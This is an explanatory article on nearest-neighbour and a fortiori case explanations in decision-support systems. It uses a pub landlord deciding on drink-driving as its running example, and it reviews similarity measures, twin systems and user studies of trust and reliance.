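# Nearest-Neighbour Case Explanations and User Trust in Decision-Support Systems

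## What is a nearest-neighbour case explanation?

A nearest-neighbour case explanation shows the user of a decision-support system an earlier case that closely resembles the current one, along with its outcome, to support the system's advice. Decision-support systems are programs that advise a person who makes the final decision. Case explanations come from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s. The approach is familiar because doctors, lawyers and lenders also justify decisions by pointing to precedents.

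The example throughout is a pub landlord who has to decide whether to hand a customer his car keys. A system predicts whether the customer is over the legal alcohol limit for driving from five facts: his gender, his frame size, how much he drank, what he ate and how long he stayed. The customer is a man of medium frame who has drunk a lot over a long evening and eaten only a snack. The system predicts that he is over the limit. Below the prediction, it shows an earlier customer who matches him on everything except that he stayed only a short time, and whose breath test put him over the limit. The landlord compares the two men before deciding whether to hand over the keys.

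The landlord is invented, but the records are real. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) used 85 visits with these five features, collected from people leaving a pub, about 52% of whom were over the limit. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) used similar records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005, which list weight instead of frame size.

Tonight's customer is the current case, the one the user must now decide on. Each recorded visit, with its known features and outcome, is a past case. A similarity measure is a rule that turns two cases' features into a number for how alike they are. The past case with the highest number when compared with the current case is the nearest neighbour. Which case is nearest depends on the rule, so if the designer gives more weight to food or less to frame size, a different visitor may appear on the landlord's screen.

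### Case-based reasoning and the appeal of precedent

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, and not just hair colour, he can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. A case-based program stores specific past cases, whereas older expert systems stored general rules. The program finds a similar case, proposes its solution, checks how well that solution works and stores the result for next time.

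The method works only if similar problems have similar solutions and the same kinds of problem keep coming back, as Leake (1996) put it in *CBR in Context*. Both conditions seem reasonable at first glance.

The pub system is a very simple version of the method. Aamodt and Plaza would hardly have called it typical, because they expected a case to be rich in detail and the program to modify an old solution to suit new circumstances. The pub system just copies the earlier man's outcome. It concludes that tonight's customer is over the limit too, even though he spread the same amount of drink over a longer evening and his body has had more time to clear it. An adjustment, which corrects a past case's outcome for one feature that differs in the current case, would account for the longer evening. The simplest explanations leave any such correction to the landlord.

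Leake listed five practical problems that case-based reasoning might ease. Four concerned engineering, such as the labour of extracting rules from experts, who often resist stating rules but readily talk about past cases. The fifth was user acceptance. Leake argued that before trusting a conclusion, a user may need to be convinced that the system reached it in a reasonable way. A case-based system can show the user an actual precedent, whereas a rule-based system can show only its rules, which the user may not understand or accept, and the neural networks of the time offered no explanation at all.

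If the screen cites a rule that a certain number of drinks in a certain number of hours puts a man over the limit, the landlord may wonder who chose the numbers. He would find it much harder to dispute that a particular man failed a breath test. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, called this the great strength of the approach, because in most applications the cases are undoubtedly true, so a suspicious user should find them easier to accept than an abstract rule.

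But a precedent can be true and still irrelevant. The earlier visitor's failed test bears on tonight's customer only if the similarity measure compares the right things, and the landlord does not see the measure. Nugent and Cunningham conceded this. The measure can incorporate a good deal of knowledge about alcohol and the body, and a novice who lacks that knowledge may not understand why the system picked this visitor.

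The claim about persuasion also went untested by experiment for years. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (2021), knew of no study that tested past cases as explanations on human subjects before 2003, when Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey asked 37 people about predictions for pub visitors.

### Deciding by cases, or attaching them afterwards

Leake also assumes that the case on the screen is the case the system used. This is true of the simplest pub system, which finds the nearest neighbour and reports that visitor's outcome as advice. Deleting that visitor's record might change the advice.

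Many systems make predictions without looking up past cases. A neural network, for example, learns from past cases by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, and then uses those numbers to make predictions. Engineers call such a model a black box because its reasoning is hard to follow from its workings. A second program can still search the records for a visitor who resembles the current one and show that visitor's case next to the network's output.

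Nugent and Cunningham built a system of this kind to explain a network's predictions of blood alcohol levels. For each explanation, the program made slightly altered copies of the current case, such as a heavier person or one who had drunk less, and collected the network's prediction for each copy. It then fitted a simple linear formula to those predictions, which indicated the features that most affected the network's predictions for similar cases. It weighted the features accordingly and searched the network's training data for the nearest neighbour. In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a man of 79 kilograms who had eaten lunch and drunk 9.9 units of alcohol over 200 minutes. The program displayed a man of 70 kilograms who had also eaten lunch, had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. A line of text attributed his lower level to the longer time and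 the slightly smaller amount of alcohol.

The comparison is sensible, but the network produced its figure of 26 before the program retrieved a case, and it would have produced the same figure if the program had retrieved a different one. The 70-kilogram man's data helped shape the network during training, but so did the data of everyone else in the training set.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call such a pairing a twin system and its explanation "post hoc", meaning added after the event. They surveyed 1,102 papers to trace the idea and proposed twinning as a general remedy for the opacity of neural networks. However, there was little evidence about users to support the proposal. Gates and Leake report that the survey found fewer than five twin systems with adequate user tests.

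The main alternative to case explanations in 2005 was to train a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, to imitate the black box. Nugent and Cunningham cite 1998 work by Domingos in which a readable substitute kept only 60% of the improvement that a more complex model had achieved, and closer imitation tends to require a bigger, less readable tree. They argued that cases avoid this trade-off between readability and accuracy about the model, because a past case stays equally simple however complicated the model is. That argument is too strong. A past case is easy to read because it does not describe the model at all. Any accuracy about the model has to come from how the program selected the case, and that selection depends on a linear formula that is itself a local imitation of the model.

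Even a system that decides by cases may not show the user the cases it used. The classifier that Cummins and Bridge used took a vote among the three most similar past cases, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The nearest neighbour can be outvoted, so the system may advise "over" even though the most similar past visitor was under. After the vote, their program ran a separate search for a case to display, which might not be one of the three that voted. It looked for someone nearer the borderline than the current case. For tonight's customer, that might be a man with a large frame who had eaten a full meal and was still over the limit. The landlord may reason that if that man was over, tonight's customer surely is too. Such a person is an a fortiori case, meaning a past case that had the advised outcome even though its features pointed to that outcome less strongly than the current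 case's do.

Cummins and Bridge did this deliberately. They distinguish transparency, which means explaining how the system found its answer, from justification, which means supporting the answer and convincing the user that it is correct, and their aim was justification. This is legitimate, just as a barrister may cite a better precedent than the one that first came to mind. But a landlord who takes the large man's case as an account of how the system reached its advice has misunderstood what the screen shows.

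### Other explanations that use examples

Several other kinds of explanation put an example in front of the user, and results for one need not carry over to the next.

A counterfactual explanation describes a situation close to the current one in which the model's output would have been different. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), a review of technical and ethical questions, credits Wachter and colleagues with bringing the method to machine learning and stresses that the change should be as small as possible. The landlord might read that the system would have put this customer under the limit if he had drunk moderately. That more moderate customer does not exist and was never tested, so the explanation is a statement about the model. The nearest unlike neighbour serves a similar purpose but is a real customer. It is the most similar past case whose outcome was the opposite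 of the one advised, say a man of medium frame who also stayed all evening but drank moderately, ate a full meal and passed his test. His result is evidence about drinkers, though he usually differs from the current customer in more ways than a made-up example would.

A prototype stands for a whole group. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) describes an image classifier that learns a set of prototypes during training, each corresponding to a patch of a training image. Given a new image, the classifier compares parts of it with the prototypes and combines the similarity scores into a decision. This procedure is nicknamed "this looks like that". A pub system that worked this way might store one typical heavy drinker and one typical light drinker and compare every customer with both. The landlord would always see the same two examples, whereas a nearest neighbour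 changes with the customer.

An influential training example is a past case that strongly affected the model's output. Koh and Liang's influence functions, which *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* (2019) lists among the ways to explain a black box, estimate which training cases those are, and they need access to the training data. The influential case may look nothing like the current one. For example, a highly unusual reading from a small woman may have changed what the network learned about alcohol's effects, and so changed tonight's prediction for a man of medium frame. Her case would be useful to an engineer, but it would confuse a landlord who was shown it as a precedent for the man's.

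### What users say, what they do and what is true of the system

Whether any of these explanations works depends on what one measures. The table lists the most important terms, with an example of each from the pub.

| Term | Meaning | In the pub |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A user's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire | The landlord answers 5 out of 5 when asked if he would trust the system's future advice |
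| Convincingness | How far a user says an explanation persuades them that the advice is correct | He says the earlier man's failed test persuades him that tonight's customer is over the limit |
| Reliance | A user's behaviour: whether the final decision follows the system's advice | The system advises "over" and he keeps the keys |
| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | He acts on a correct "over", and on another night refuses the keys to a drunk man whom the system has cleared |
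| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice | The system clears a man who is over the limit, and he hands back the keys |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | The system correctly advises "over", but he thinks the man looks sober and hands back the keys |
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects what produced the system's output | The screen shows the visitor whose outcome the system copied |

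Trust and convincingness are both self-reported and easily confused. In 2023, Gates and colleagues asked participants to rate separately, on five-point scales, whether an explanation was convincing and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions. A landlord may find a precedent wholly convincing because the earlier drinker closely resembles tonight's, yet still distrust the system because it made a bad mistake last Friday. The participants rated explanations but never had to make a decision about a drinker themselves, so the study did not measure reliance.

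Reliance is about what a person does with the advice in each decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of human decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on that advice appropriately. In a hypothetical example, the system advises on twenty customers and is right about fifteen. One landlord gives it the highest trust rating and follows it every time, so he makes fifteen good decisions and five bad ones, all five through over-reliance. A landlady rates it 2 out of 5. She studies each past case suspiciously, follows the fifteen correct pieces of advice and rejects the other five, so her reliance is entirely appropriate despite her low trust. Her brother trusts the system no more than she does, but his insurer requires him to follow it, so he makes the same five mistakes as the first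 landlord.

Even a simple count of how often people follow advice can be misleading. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user who follows every recommendation from a highly accurate system will do well without exercising any judgement, and that agreement may be coincidental. For example, the landlord may have already decided to keep the keys before he saw the advice.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the system produced its advice, not on the user. Two pubs could have identical screens showing tonight's customer, the advice "over", and an earlier visitor who failed his breath test. In one pub, the system copied that visitor's outcome. In the other, a neural network made the prediction and a second program found the visitor afterwards. Only the first explanation shows where the advice came from, but the two landlords see the same screen, so they have no reason to differ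 in what they say or in what they do with the keys.

A faithful explanation can also accompany bad advice. The system may accurately show the visitor whose case produced the wrong prediction. Gates and colleagues chose the twelve drinkers in their study so that the prediction would be wrong for about half of them, and did not tell participants which half. Both the right and the wrong predictions came with real precedents.

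## Which past case should be shown, and how is it found?

The usual similarity measure is a weighted average. Each feature gets a mark between 0 and 1 for how closely the two cases match on it, and a weight for how much it matters. Cummins and Bridge used this version:

similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ is the mark for the first feature, w₁ is its weight and n is the number of features. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1.

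For a categorical feature, such as gender, the mark is 1 if the two cases have the same value and 0 if they don't. For a numeric feature, such as units of alcohol, the mark depends on the size of the gap:

s = 1 − (gap between the two values ÷ range of the feature)

A feature's range is the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. If drinkers can have from 0 to 20 units, two people who had 14 and 9 units differ by a quarter of the range, so their mark is 0.75.

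### A worked example

Suppose tonight's customer weighs 80 kilograms and has drunk 14 units in 240 minutes, with only a snack to eat. The landlord's file holds three invented past cases, Aidan, Brendan and Colm. The ranges are 60 kilograms, 20 units and 300 minutes. The table shows each man's details, with his mark for each feature in brackets.

| | Tonight's customer | Aidan | Brendan | Colm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
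| Gender | Male | Male (1) | Male (1) | Male (1) |
| Body weight | 80 kg | 80 kg (1) | 95 kg (0.75) | 80 kg (1) |
| Meal | Snack | Snack (1) | Full meal (0) | Full meal (0) |
| Alcohol | 14 units | 14 units (1) | 13 units (0.95) | 9 units (0.75) |
| Time | 240 min | 90 min (0.5) | 240 min (1) | 240 min (1) |
| Breath test | Unknown | Over | Over | Under |
| Similarity with equal weights | | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
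| Similarity with triple weight on time | | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

With equal weights, Aidan's marks add up to 4.5 out of 5, which makes him the nearest neighbour at 0.90. A system that copies the nearest neighbour's outcome advises "over". If the designer gives time three times the weight of any other feature, Aidan's short stay lowers his score more, Colm becomes the nearest neighbour, and the advice changes to "under" even though the records are the same. A vote among all three men would still give "over", because Aidan and Brendan together outweigh Colm.

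The marks for individual features matter as well as the weights. Under the all-or-nothing rule for categories, a snack is as different from no food as it is from a full meal. Cummins and Bridge suggest putting the meals in order (none, snack, lunch, full) and counting the steps between them. A snack and a full meal are two steps apart out of a possible three, so they get a mark of one third. With that change, doubling the weight on time is already enough to make Colm the nearest neighbour.

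Cummins and Bridge set all their feature weights to 1, and Gates and colleagues also weighted the features equally in 2023. Equal weighting is itself an assumption about importance, in this case that a person's gender matters as much as how much they have drunk.

### Taking the weights from a black-box model

When a neural network makes the prediction, the designer can try to derive the feature weights from the network. The simplest approach is to calculate each feature's average importance to the network and use these global weights for every customer. But a feature's importance can vary from one customer to the next. For example, body weight makes no difference to the blood alcohol level of someone who has drunk nothing.

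Nugent and Cunningham therefore derived new local weights for each current case, using the altered copies and the simple linear formula described earlier. In one of their examples, a man weighed 73 kilograms and had spent 210 minutes in the pub without drinking. The program found that only alcohol mattered to the network's prediction for him. It retrieved the case of a 69-kilogram man who had also drunk nothing, and reported no significant differences between the two. With global weights, the program would still have compared their body weights.

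Fitting the linear formula takes some care because blood alcohol rises as the body absorbs it, reaches a peak and then falls. If the altered copies fall on both sides of the peak, a straight line through them might be nearly flat, which would suggest that time hardly matters. Nugent and Cunningham gave more influence to the copies most like the current case, so that the line followed the slope of the curve at that point. They then used the steepness of the line for each feature as that feature's weight in the search for a past case. They published sample explanations that they considered convincing, but in 2005 they did not test them on users.

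Twin systems apply the same idea to neural networks in general. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) defines them as a network and a case retriever that work from the same data, with the retriever using feature weights taken from the network. Keane and Kenny trace the arrangement to Shin and colleagues, who appear to have been the first to pair the two explicitly for explanation and to compare several ways of extracting the weights. In more than 25 years of work on such hybrids, fewer than a handful of papers seriously examined which weighting scheme best describes a network.

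*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) favours comparing cases by their contributions to the prediction. A network's many small units respond to each input with varying strength, and most programs that look for similar examples compare these strengths directly. Twin systems first multiply each response by the strength of that unit's connection to the predicted outcome, which gives the unit's contribution. For instance, two customers might both activate a unit that responds to small meals, but if that unit has almost no connection to "over", the resemblance should count for little.

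The paper gives the example of a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 1. The retrieved example was a 1 that resembled the badly written 6, which gives the user some idea of how the mistake happened. The paper also reports that weighting by contribution makes the retriever's predictions match the network's more closely, and treats this as evidence that the retriever has captured the network's reasoning. Matching predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because two systems can agree on most answers while relying on different features. A separate test is needed to show whether a similarity measure reflects the model.

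### Using neighbours to check the advice

Past cases can also give the user a reason to doubt the advice. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts et al., 2019) describes a tool built on this principle for analysts at a large Dutch bank. A model flags suspicious transactions, and an analyst decides which of them are fraudulent. For each alert, the tool retrieves similar past transactions and plots them as dots around it, with the most similar ones closest. The colour of each dot shows whether that transaction was actually fraudulent. If most of the nearby transactions were legitimate, the analyst has reason to think the alert is a false alarm.

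The method depends on knowing the true outcomes. In money laundering, for example, investigators often never learn them, and Weerts and colleagues recommend marking unverified cases in a different colour.

Weerts and colleagues compared several ways of measuring similarity. Comparing the raw features ignores the model. If the model treats payments above $10,000 differently from smaller ones, two otherwise identical payments just either side of that threshold look like close neighbours, even though the model may have handled them completely differently. The alternative is to compare explanations of the model's output. For this they used SHAP, a method from game theory that calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the model's confidence. Two payments then count as similar if the same features pushed the model in the same direction by similar amounts. They also tried comparing raw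 features weighted by global SHAP values and by local ones.

To compare the measures, they simulated an analyst whose confidence in an alert is the share of neighbours that were truly positive, with closer neighbours counting for more. In the pub example, if distance is one minus similarity, Aidan is at 0.10, Brendan at 0.26 and Colm at 0.25. Weighting each man by one divided by his distance makes the simulated landlord about 78% confident that tonight's customer is over, compared with 67% if the three men counted equally.

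On the bank's data and two of three public data sets, the simulated analyst mostly ranked the alerts better than the model's own confidence score did. On the third public data set, which concerns people's incomes, the analyst did worse on average. Comparing SHAP explanations gave the best results on all but one data set. Giving every neighbour an equal vote regardless of distance was always the worst strategy.

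On the fraud data and one of the public sets, the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a single nearest neighbour, as Nugent and Cunningham proposed, may not be enough evidence for this kind of work. A single case can also hide a close vote. Cummins and Bridge describe two past cases, each with a similarity of 0.4, that vote "over", and one with a similarity of 0.75 that votes "under". "Over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75, but a landlord who saw only one of the three cases would not know how close the vote was. They suggest showing a case for each outcome when the vote is close.

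These results depend on how the simulated analyst behaves. Four real fraud analysts tried the tool in 2019 and rated it useful and easy to use, but the study did not measure whether their decisions improved. The study is evidence that the neighbours' outcomes contain useful information, but not that people would use that information well.

### When a match counts against the advice

The similarity formula raises a past case's score for every matching feature, whichever outcome that feature supports. McSherry objected to this in 2003. According to Gates and colleagues, he argued that a shared feature may not strengthen the prediction if it counts against the predicted outcome.

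Brendan and tonight's customer both spent 240 minutes in the pub, so Brendan gets a full mark for that match. But for a given amount of alcohol, a long stay suggests a lower reading. A landlord who sees the two long stays side by side might conclude the opposite, that staying late puts people over the limit. Nugent and Cunningham accepted that simply presenting a case could mislead users in this way.

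McSherry's solution, a program called ProCon, showed the user how the features of a case related to the predicted outcome. It used a naive Bayes model, a simple statistical model that estimates how strongly each feature, taken separately, goes with each outcome across all the records. Sørmo and Cassens pointed out in 2004 that such a program can miss interactions between features. In the pub example, people who stay longer probably drink more, so across the whole file long stays may well go with failed breath tests, and the program would list a long stay as a reason for "over". But once the landlord knows how much the man drank, the same long stay is a reason for "under". Nugent and Cunningham's altered copies avoid this mistake because each copy changes only one feature.

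### The argument for a less similar case

Differences between cases can strengthen an argument, and matches can weaken it. Aidan is the nearest neighbour by a wide margin, but he drank his 14 units in 90 minutes, so his failed test is unsurprising. Tonight's customer has had two and a half hours longer and might conceivably pass.

Brendan matches the customer less well than Aidan does, scoring 0.74 to Aidan's 0.90. He is 15 kilograms heavier than the customer, ate a full meal and drank one unit less over the same length of time. Each difference should have made him less likely to be over the limit, but he was still over it. That makes Brendan an a fortiori case and a stronger argument than Aidan, despite the lower score.

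The argument assumes that each feature affects the outcome in the expected direction and that nothing important is missing from the record. If Brendan drank at home before he arrived, the landlord can infer much less from his failed test.

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, designed a method to find such cases. It keeps the weighted average but replaces the similarity marks with marks for how useful each feature value would be in an explanation. Any past case with the opposite outcome scores zero. For the rest, an expert draws a graph for each feature that sets the marks. When the advice is "over", a past drinker who had less than the current customer gets a high mark for alcohol and one who had more gets a low mark. The high marks tail off as the gap widens, so that the program doesn't pick someone too different to be a sensible comparison. When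 the advice is "under", people who drank more get the higher marks.

In the 2004 user test that Cummins and Bridge report, an expert preferred the case chosen by this method to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the current case. The theory predicts this, since a perfect match leaves nothing to dispute. Still, nine judgements by an expert are a very small basis for a general rule.

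The method is also laborious. The expert needs a separate graph for every combination of feature and outcome, which means ten graphs even for the pub's five features. The expert also has to know in advance which differences users will find persuasive.

### Finding the borderline without an expert

Cummins and Bridge used the nearest unlike neighbour to find the same kind of case without the graphs, and *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) credits them as the first to do so. If the current case is over the limit and its nearest unlike neighbour is under it, the borderline must lie between them, and so should a good a fortiori case.

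They proposed three versions. The first, Sim-Miss, searches the past cases with the advised outcome and picks the one most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour. In the example, that neighbour is Colm, who passed. Aidan's similarity to Colm is 0.65 and Brendan's is 0.91, so the program displays Brendan. It needs no knowledge of food or body weight to do this.

Sim-Miss can go wrong if the "over" cases are scattered, because a man might closely resemble Colm and yet have little in common with tonight's customer. Global-Sim therefore requires the displayed case to be more similar to the current case than the nearest unlike neighbour is. Brendan's similarity to tonight's customer is 0.74 and Colm's is 0.75, so the program rules Brendan out and is left with Aidan.

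Attr-Sim counts the features on which each candidate is closer to the current case than the nearest unlike neighbour is, and picks the candidate with the highest count. Aidan is closer than Colm on food and alcohol, while Brendan is closer only on alcohol, so Attr-Sim also picks Aidan. Three records are too few to judge the two stricter versions fairly, but the example shows how extra conditions can exclude the better argument.

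When a system decides by vote, a stray case with the opposite outcome can lie beside the current one, far from the real borderline. Cummins and Bridge therefore accept an unlike neighbour only if it is further from the most similar case with the advised outcome than the current case is. Colm passes this check easily.

In 2006 they tested all three versions against Doyle and colleagues' method, using their Dublin pub records. First they measured how often each method found no suitable case and had to fall back on the most similar case with the advised outcome. Then they asked 30 staff and students in their own department which of two explanations for a correct prediction was more convincing. Each person made six comparisons, so each method appeared 90 times.

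| Method | Fell back on the most similar case | Preferred, out of 90 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle and colleagues' graphs | 5% | 14 |
| Sim-Miss | 20% | 61 |
| Global-Sim | 41% | 36 |
| Attr-Sim | 24% | 57 |

Participants preferred Sim-Miss to the expert's graphs by 27 votes to 2. The result surprised Cummins and Bridge, who suspected that the graphs they had used were wrong for this subject. Sixteen of the 30 participants had already heard of the idea of showing more borderline cases, but their preferences were much like those of the other 14.

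Cummins and Bridge deliberately excluded every explanation in which a method had fallen back on the most similar case, so participants compared only different ways of looking for a fortiori cases. The experiment therefore does not show that people find a fortiori cases more convincing than nearest neighbours. It measured only convincingness, and because every prediction was correct, it could not have detected explanations that made people believe a wrong prediction.

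The program in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, 2009) instead fits a logistic regression, a model that outputs a probability, to past cases near the current one. It uses this model to estimate how likely each nearby candidate was to have the advised outcome, and displays the least likely. If the model put Aidan's chance of being over at 95% and Brendan's at 60%, the program would show the landlord Brendan's case. The same model can also indicate how much each difference between the two men matters.

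### Do people prefer the stronger argument?

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, 2006) reports the broadest test of the idea. It covered decisions to admit or discharge children with bronchiolitis (a viral infection of the airways), an e-clinic, and drink-driving. Participants saw the system's advice, a past case, a text giving points for and against the advice, and an estimate of the system's confidence.

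According to Gates and colleagues, participants found past cases useful in all three subjects but disagreed about which cases were best. For bronchiolitis, they favoured the cases picked out using the expert's graphs as closer to the borderline, but they did not for blood alcohol or the e-clinic. Doyle and colleagues suggested that bronchiolitis is more complicated, so it is less obvious which way each feature should shift the decision. Perhaps a landlord can look at an ordinary nearest neighbour and mentally adjust for a longer evening of drinking, whereas a doctor comparing two sick infants needs a case chosen with such differences already taken into account.

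That explanation is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to predict. An a fortiori argument persuades only people who can see that the past case was less likely than the current one to have the outcome, and that should be easier to see with beer than with bronchiolitis.

Faulty graphs are another possible reason. In the blood-alcohol domain, the graphs did not come out ahead in Doyle and colleagues' study, and they did much worse than Cummins and Bridge's methods in the same year. The a fortiori principle may be sound for drinkers even if the hand-drawn graphs applied it poorly. The bronchiolitis result is also weaker if it depended on tuning. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reports that in one of the 2006 user tests the researchers had to redefine the graphs halfway through to fit users' judgements better. A direct comparison between Sim-Miss and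 the plain nearest neighbour would help settle the matter, but neither 2006 study made one.

Doyle and colleagues also tried adding the nearest unlike neighbour to the display. It helped when participants thought the advice was wrong but made little difference overall. In Gates and colleagues' 2023 test, it lowered ratings.

### The risks of borderline cases

Cases near the borderline are more likely than others to contain errors. If the breathalyser misread a sober man as over the limit, his record shows someone who had drunk very little and still failed the test, which is the kind of case an a fortiori search selects. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that their methods are especially exposed to this problem because they choose the most borderline case. One remedy they suggest is to choose a case from the middle of the eligible group instead. A nearest-neighbour search can also return a bad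 record, but it isn't biased towards them.

An a fortiori case may also teach the user something false about causes. Aryal and Keane connect these cases with what psychologists call semi-factuals, statements that the outcome would have been the same even if something had been different. They describe a 2002 study by McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who learned that he would have reacted to the banana split as well saw his choice of dessert as less of a cause. Similarly, a landlord who learns that Brendan was over the limit despite a full meal may conclude that food makes no difference. Aryal and Keane add that semi-factuals discourage people from questioning an outcome. That is useful when the advice is right, but it could encourage over-reliance when the advice is wrong.

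More recent work tries to fix the problem of causes by naming the feature that kept the outcome the same. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) give the example of a borrower who learns that he could have asked for a much larger loan and still been accepted, because his credit score is good enough. For tonight's customer, the screen might explain that he would be over the limit even after a full meal because he has drunk 14 units. In 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals produced by eight earlier methods, Aryal and Keane found that as one feature moved towards the borderline and lost influence, another gained influence and kept the outcome the same. In their user studies, people preferred explanations that named this second feature to ones that left it out.

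Most of those 10,000 examples were synthetic, however, so they lack the main attraction of a precedent, which is that it really happened. The 2026 studies also compared fuller semi-factuals with simpler ones, so they did not answer the question from 2006 of whether a landlord would be better served by seeing Aidan's record or Brendan's.

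## Does showing a similar case raise trust?

A similar past case will probably convince the landlord more than a rule would, but it may not increase his trust in the system. In a 2003 study, lay people preferred cases to rules. In 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, similar cases made no detectable difference to trust, but the system's mistakes clearly reduced it. When people judged whether a decision about a person was fair, past cases did slightly worse than other explanations. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. All of this evidence predates 2025.

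### Cases against rules

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey ran their 2003 experiment with a case-based system that predicted blood alcohol levels. Their 37 participants found past cases significantly more convincing than rules as explanations of the system's predictions. Nugent and Cunningham later cited this result to support the claim that cases are more convincing than rules in some domains.

Suppose the landlord reads a rule that anyone who has drunk more than 11 units without a full meal is over the limit, and gives it 2 out of 5. He then reads about Aidan's failed breath test and gives that 4. His scores show that he finds Aidan's case more convincing than the rule, but not whether he trusts the system or whether a precedent for a wrong prediction would have convinced him just as well. The gap also depends on the rule, since a clearer one might have scored 4 too.

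In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) looked at users' confidence in the system. Alongside the past case, they showed a short text about how its features related to the outcome and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be right. After a preliminary user evaluation, they concluded that being right matters for users' confidence. Notes of caution seemed to damage that confidence when the system was uncertain.

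This is awkward for a designer, because a warning that Aidan drank much faster than tonight's customer may be both the most useful line on the landlord's screen and the one that makes him doubt the advice. He should doubt the advice if it is wrong, but his doubt counts as a failure on an average confidence score whether the advice is right or wrong.

### Similar cases and the system's mistakes

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked people directly about trust. They recruited 349 people online for two experiments with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Participants saw a series of digits, each with the network's reading, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the reading was correct. Some participants also saw the three nearest neighbours from the network's training data, which a twin system had retrieved. The rest saw three unrelated digits,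 so that both groups had about the same amount to look at. At the end, everyone answered eight questions about their trust in the system and eight about their satisfaction with it.

Almost anyone can read a digit, so participants could spot the mistakes themselves. The similar cases could make a wrong answer understandable, as with the misread 6 described earlier, but it was still wrong.

The experiments extended an earlier one by Kenny and colleagues, which was not published until 2021. Participants in that earlier experiment saw 24 correct readings and 6 wrong ones, although the real network was right about 99% of the time. Seeing similar cases did not change how they rated the correct readings, but it made the wrong ones seem more correct. It had no effect on trust or satisfaction. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the 20% error rate had put participants off so much that no explanation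 could restore their trust.

Ford and colleagues tested this by varying the error rate. In the first experiment, 165 people saw error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%. In the second, 184 people saw rates of 4%, 12%, 20% or 28%. The table gives average ratings of correctness, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly").

| | Without similar cases | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings, first experiment | 1.62 | 1.82 |
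| Wrong readings, second experiment | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Correct readings, first experiment | 4.67 | 4.73 |

The difference for wrong readings was statistically significant in both experiments but small, accounting for 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings. People who saw similar cases still mostly disagreed that the wrong readings were correct. Ford and colleagues think the cases made the network look consistent, as though its errors were sensible results of misleading data. The difference for correct readings was not significant in either experiment.

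Similar cases had no significant effect on trust in either experiment. That counts against Kenny and colleagues' suspicion, because some participants saw only one mistake in 25 or 30 readings and the cases still did not raise their trust.

The error rate did affect trust. In the first experiment, people who saw a 3% error rate were the most confident in the system, at 4.28 out of 5. Trust was much lower at 30% and barely changed from there to 60%. In the second experiment, people who saw one mistake in 25 readings rated the system's overall correctness higher than people who saw three.

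Yet people who saw more mistakes judged each one less harshly. The average correctness rating for wrong readings was 1.23 at an error rate of 3% and 1.99 at 60%. Perhaps a single mistake stands out, and people become more lenient by the time they have seen eighteen. Because these ratings rose as trust in the system fell, a researcher who collected only the ratings could have drawn the wrong conclusion about trust.

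Ford and colleagues found no effect on trust, but they recruited only enough people to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also mention a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, in which 33 people assessed a program that identified leaves and some ways of displaying examples improved trust. The participants were not botanists, and Yang and colleagues asked about trust after each prediction instead of once at the end. Similar cases may raise trust more when users cannot check the answer themselves. The landlord can't tell a man's blood alcohol level by looking at him, so he would also find it harder to notice that a prediction is wrong when the precedent is persuasive.

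### Which examples make a system look capable?

In 2019, Cai and colleagues studied 1,150 lay users of an online game in which people draw an object and a program tries to recognise it. They compared two kinds of example. Someone who had tried to draw a bicycle might see other people's sketches of bicycles, or similar-looking sketches of other things, such as spectacles.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *EUCA*, a guide to designing explanations for people without technical knowledge. Users who saw examples of the intended object felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Seeing similar sketches of other objects did not always improve their opinion of the system, because these sketches exposed its limitations and could be confusing.

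The first kind, a set of ordinary bicycles, works more like a prototype, because it mainly shows what the program recognises as a bicycle. Jin and colleagues call these "similar examples", which makes the result sound more like support for nearest neighbours than it is. The spectacles are closer to what a similarity search might find for a bad drawing of a bicycle. In the pub example, they correspond to Colm, who resembled tonight's customer but passed his breath test.

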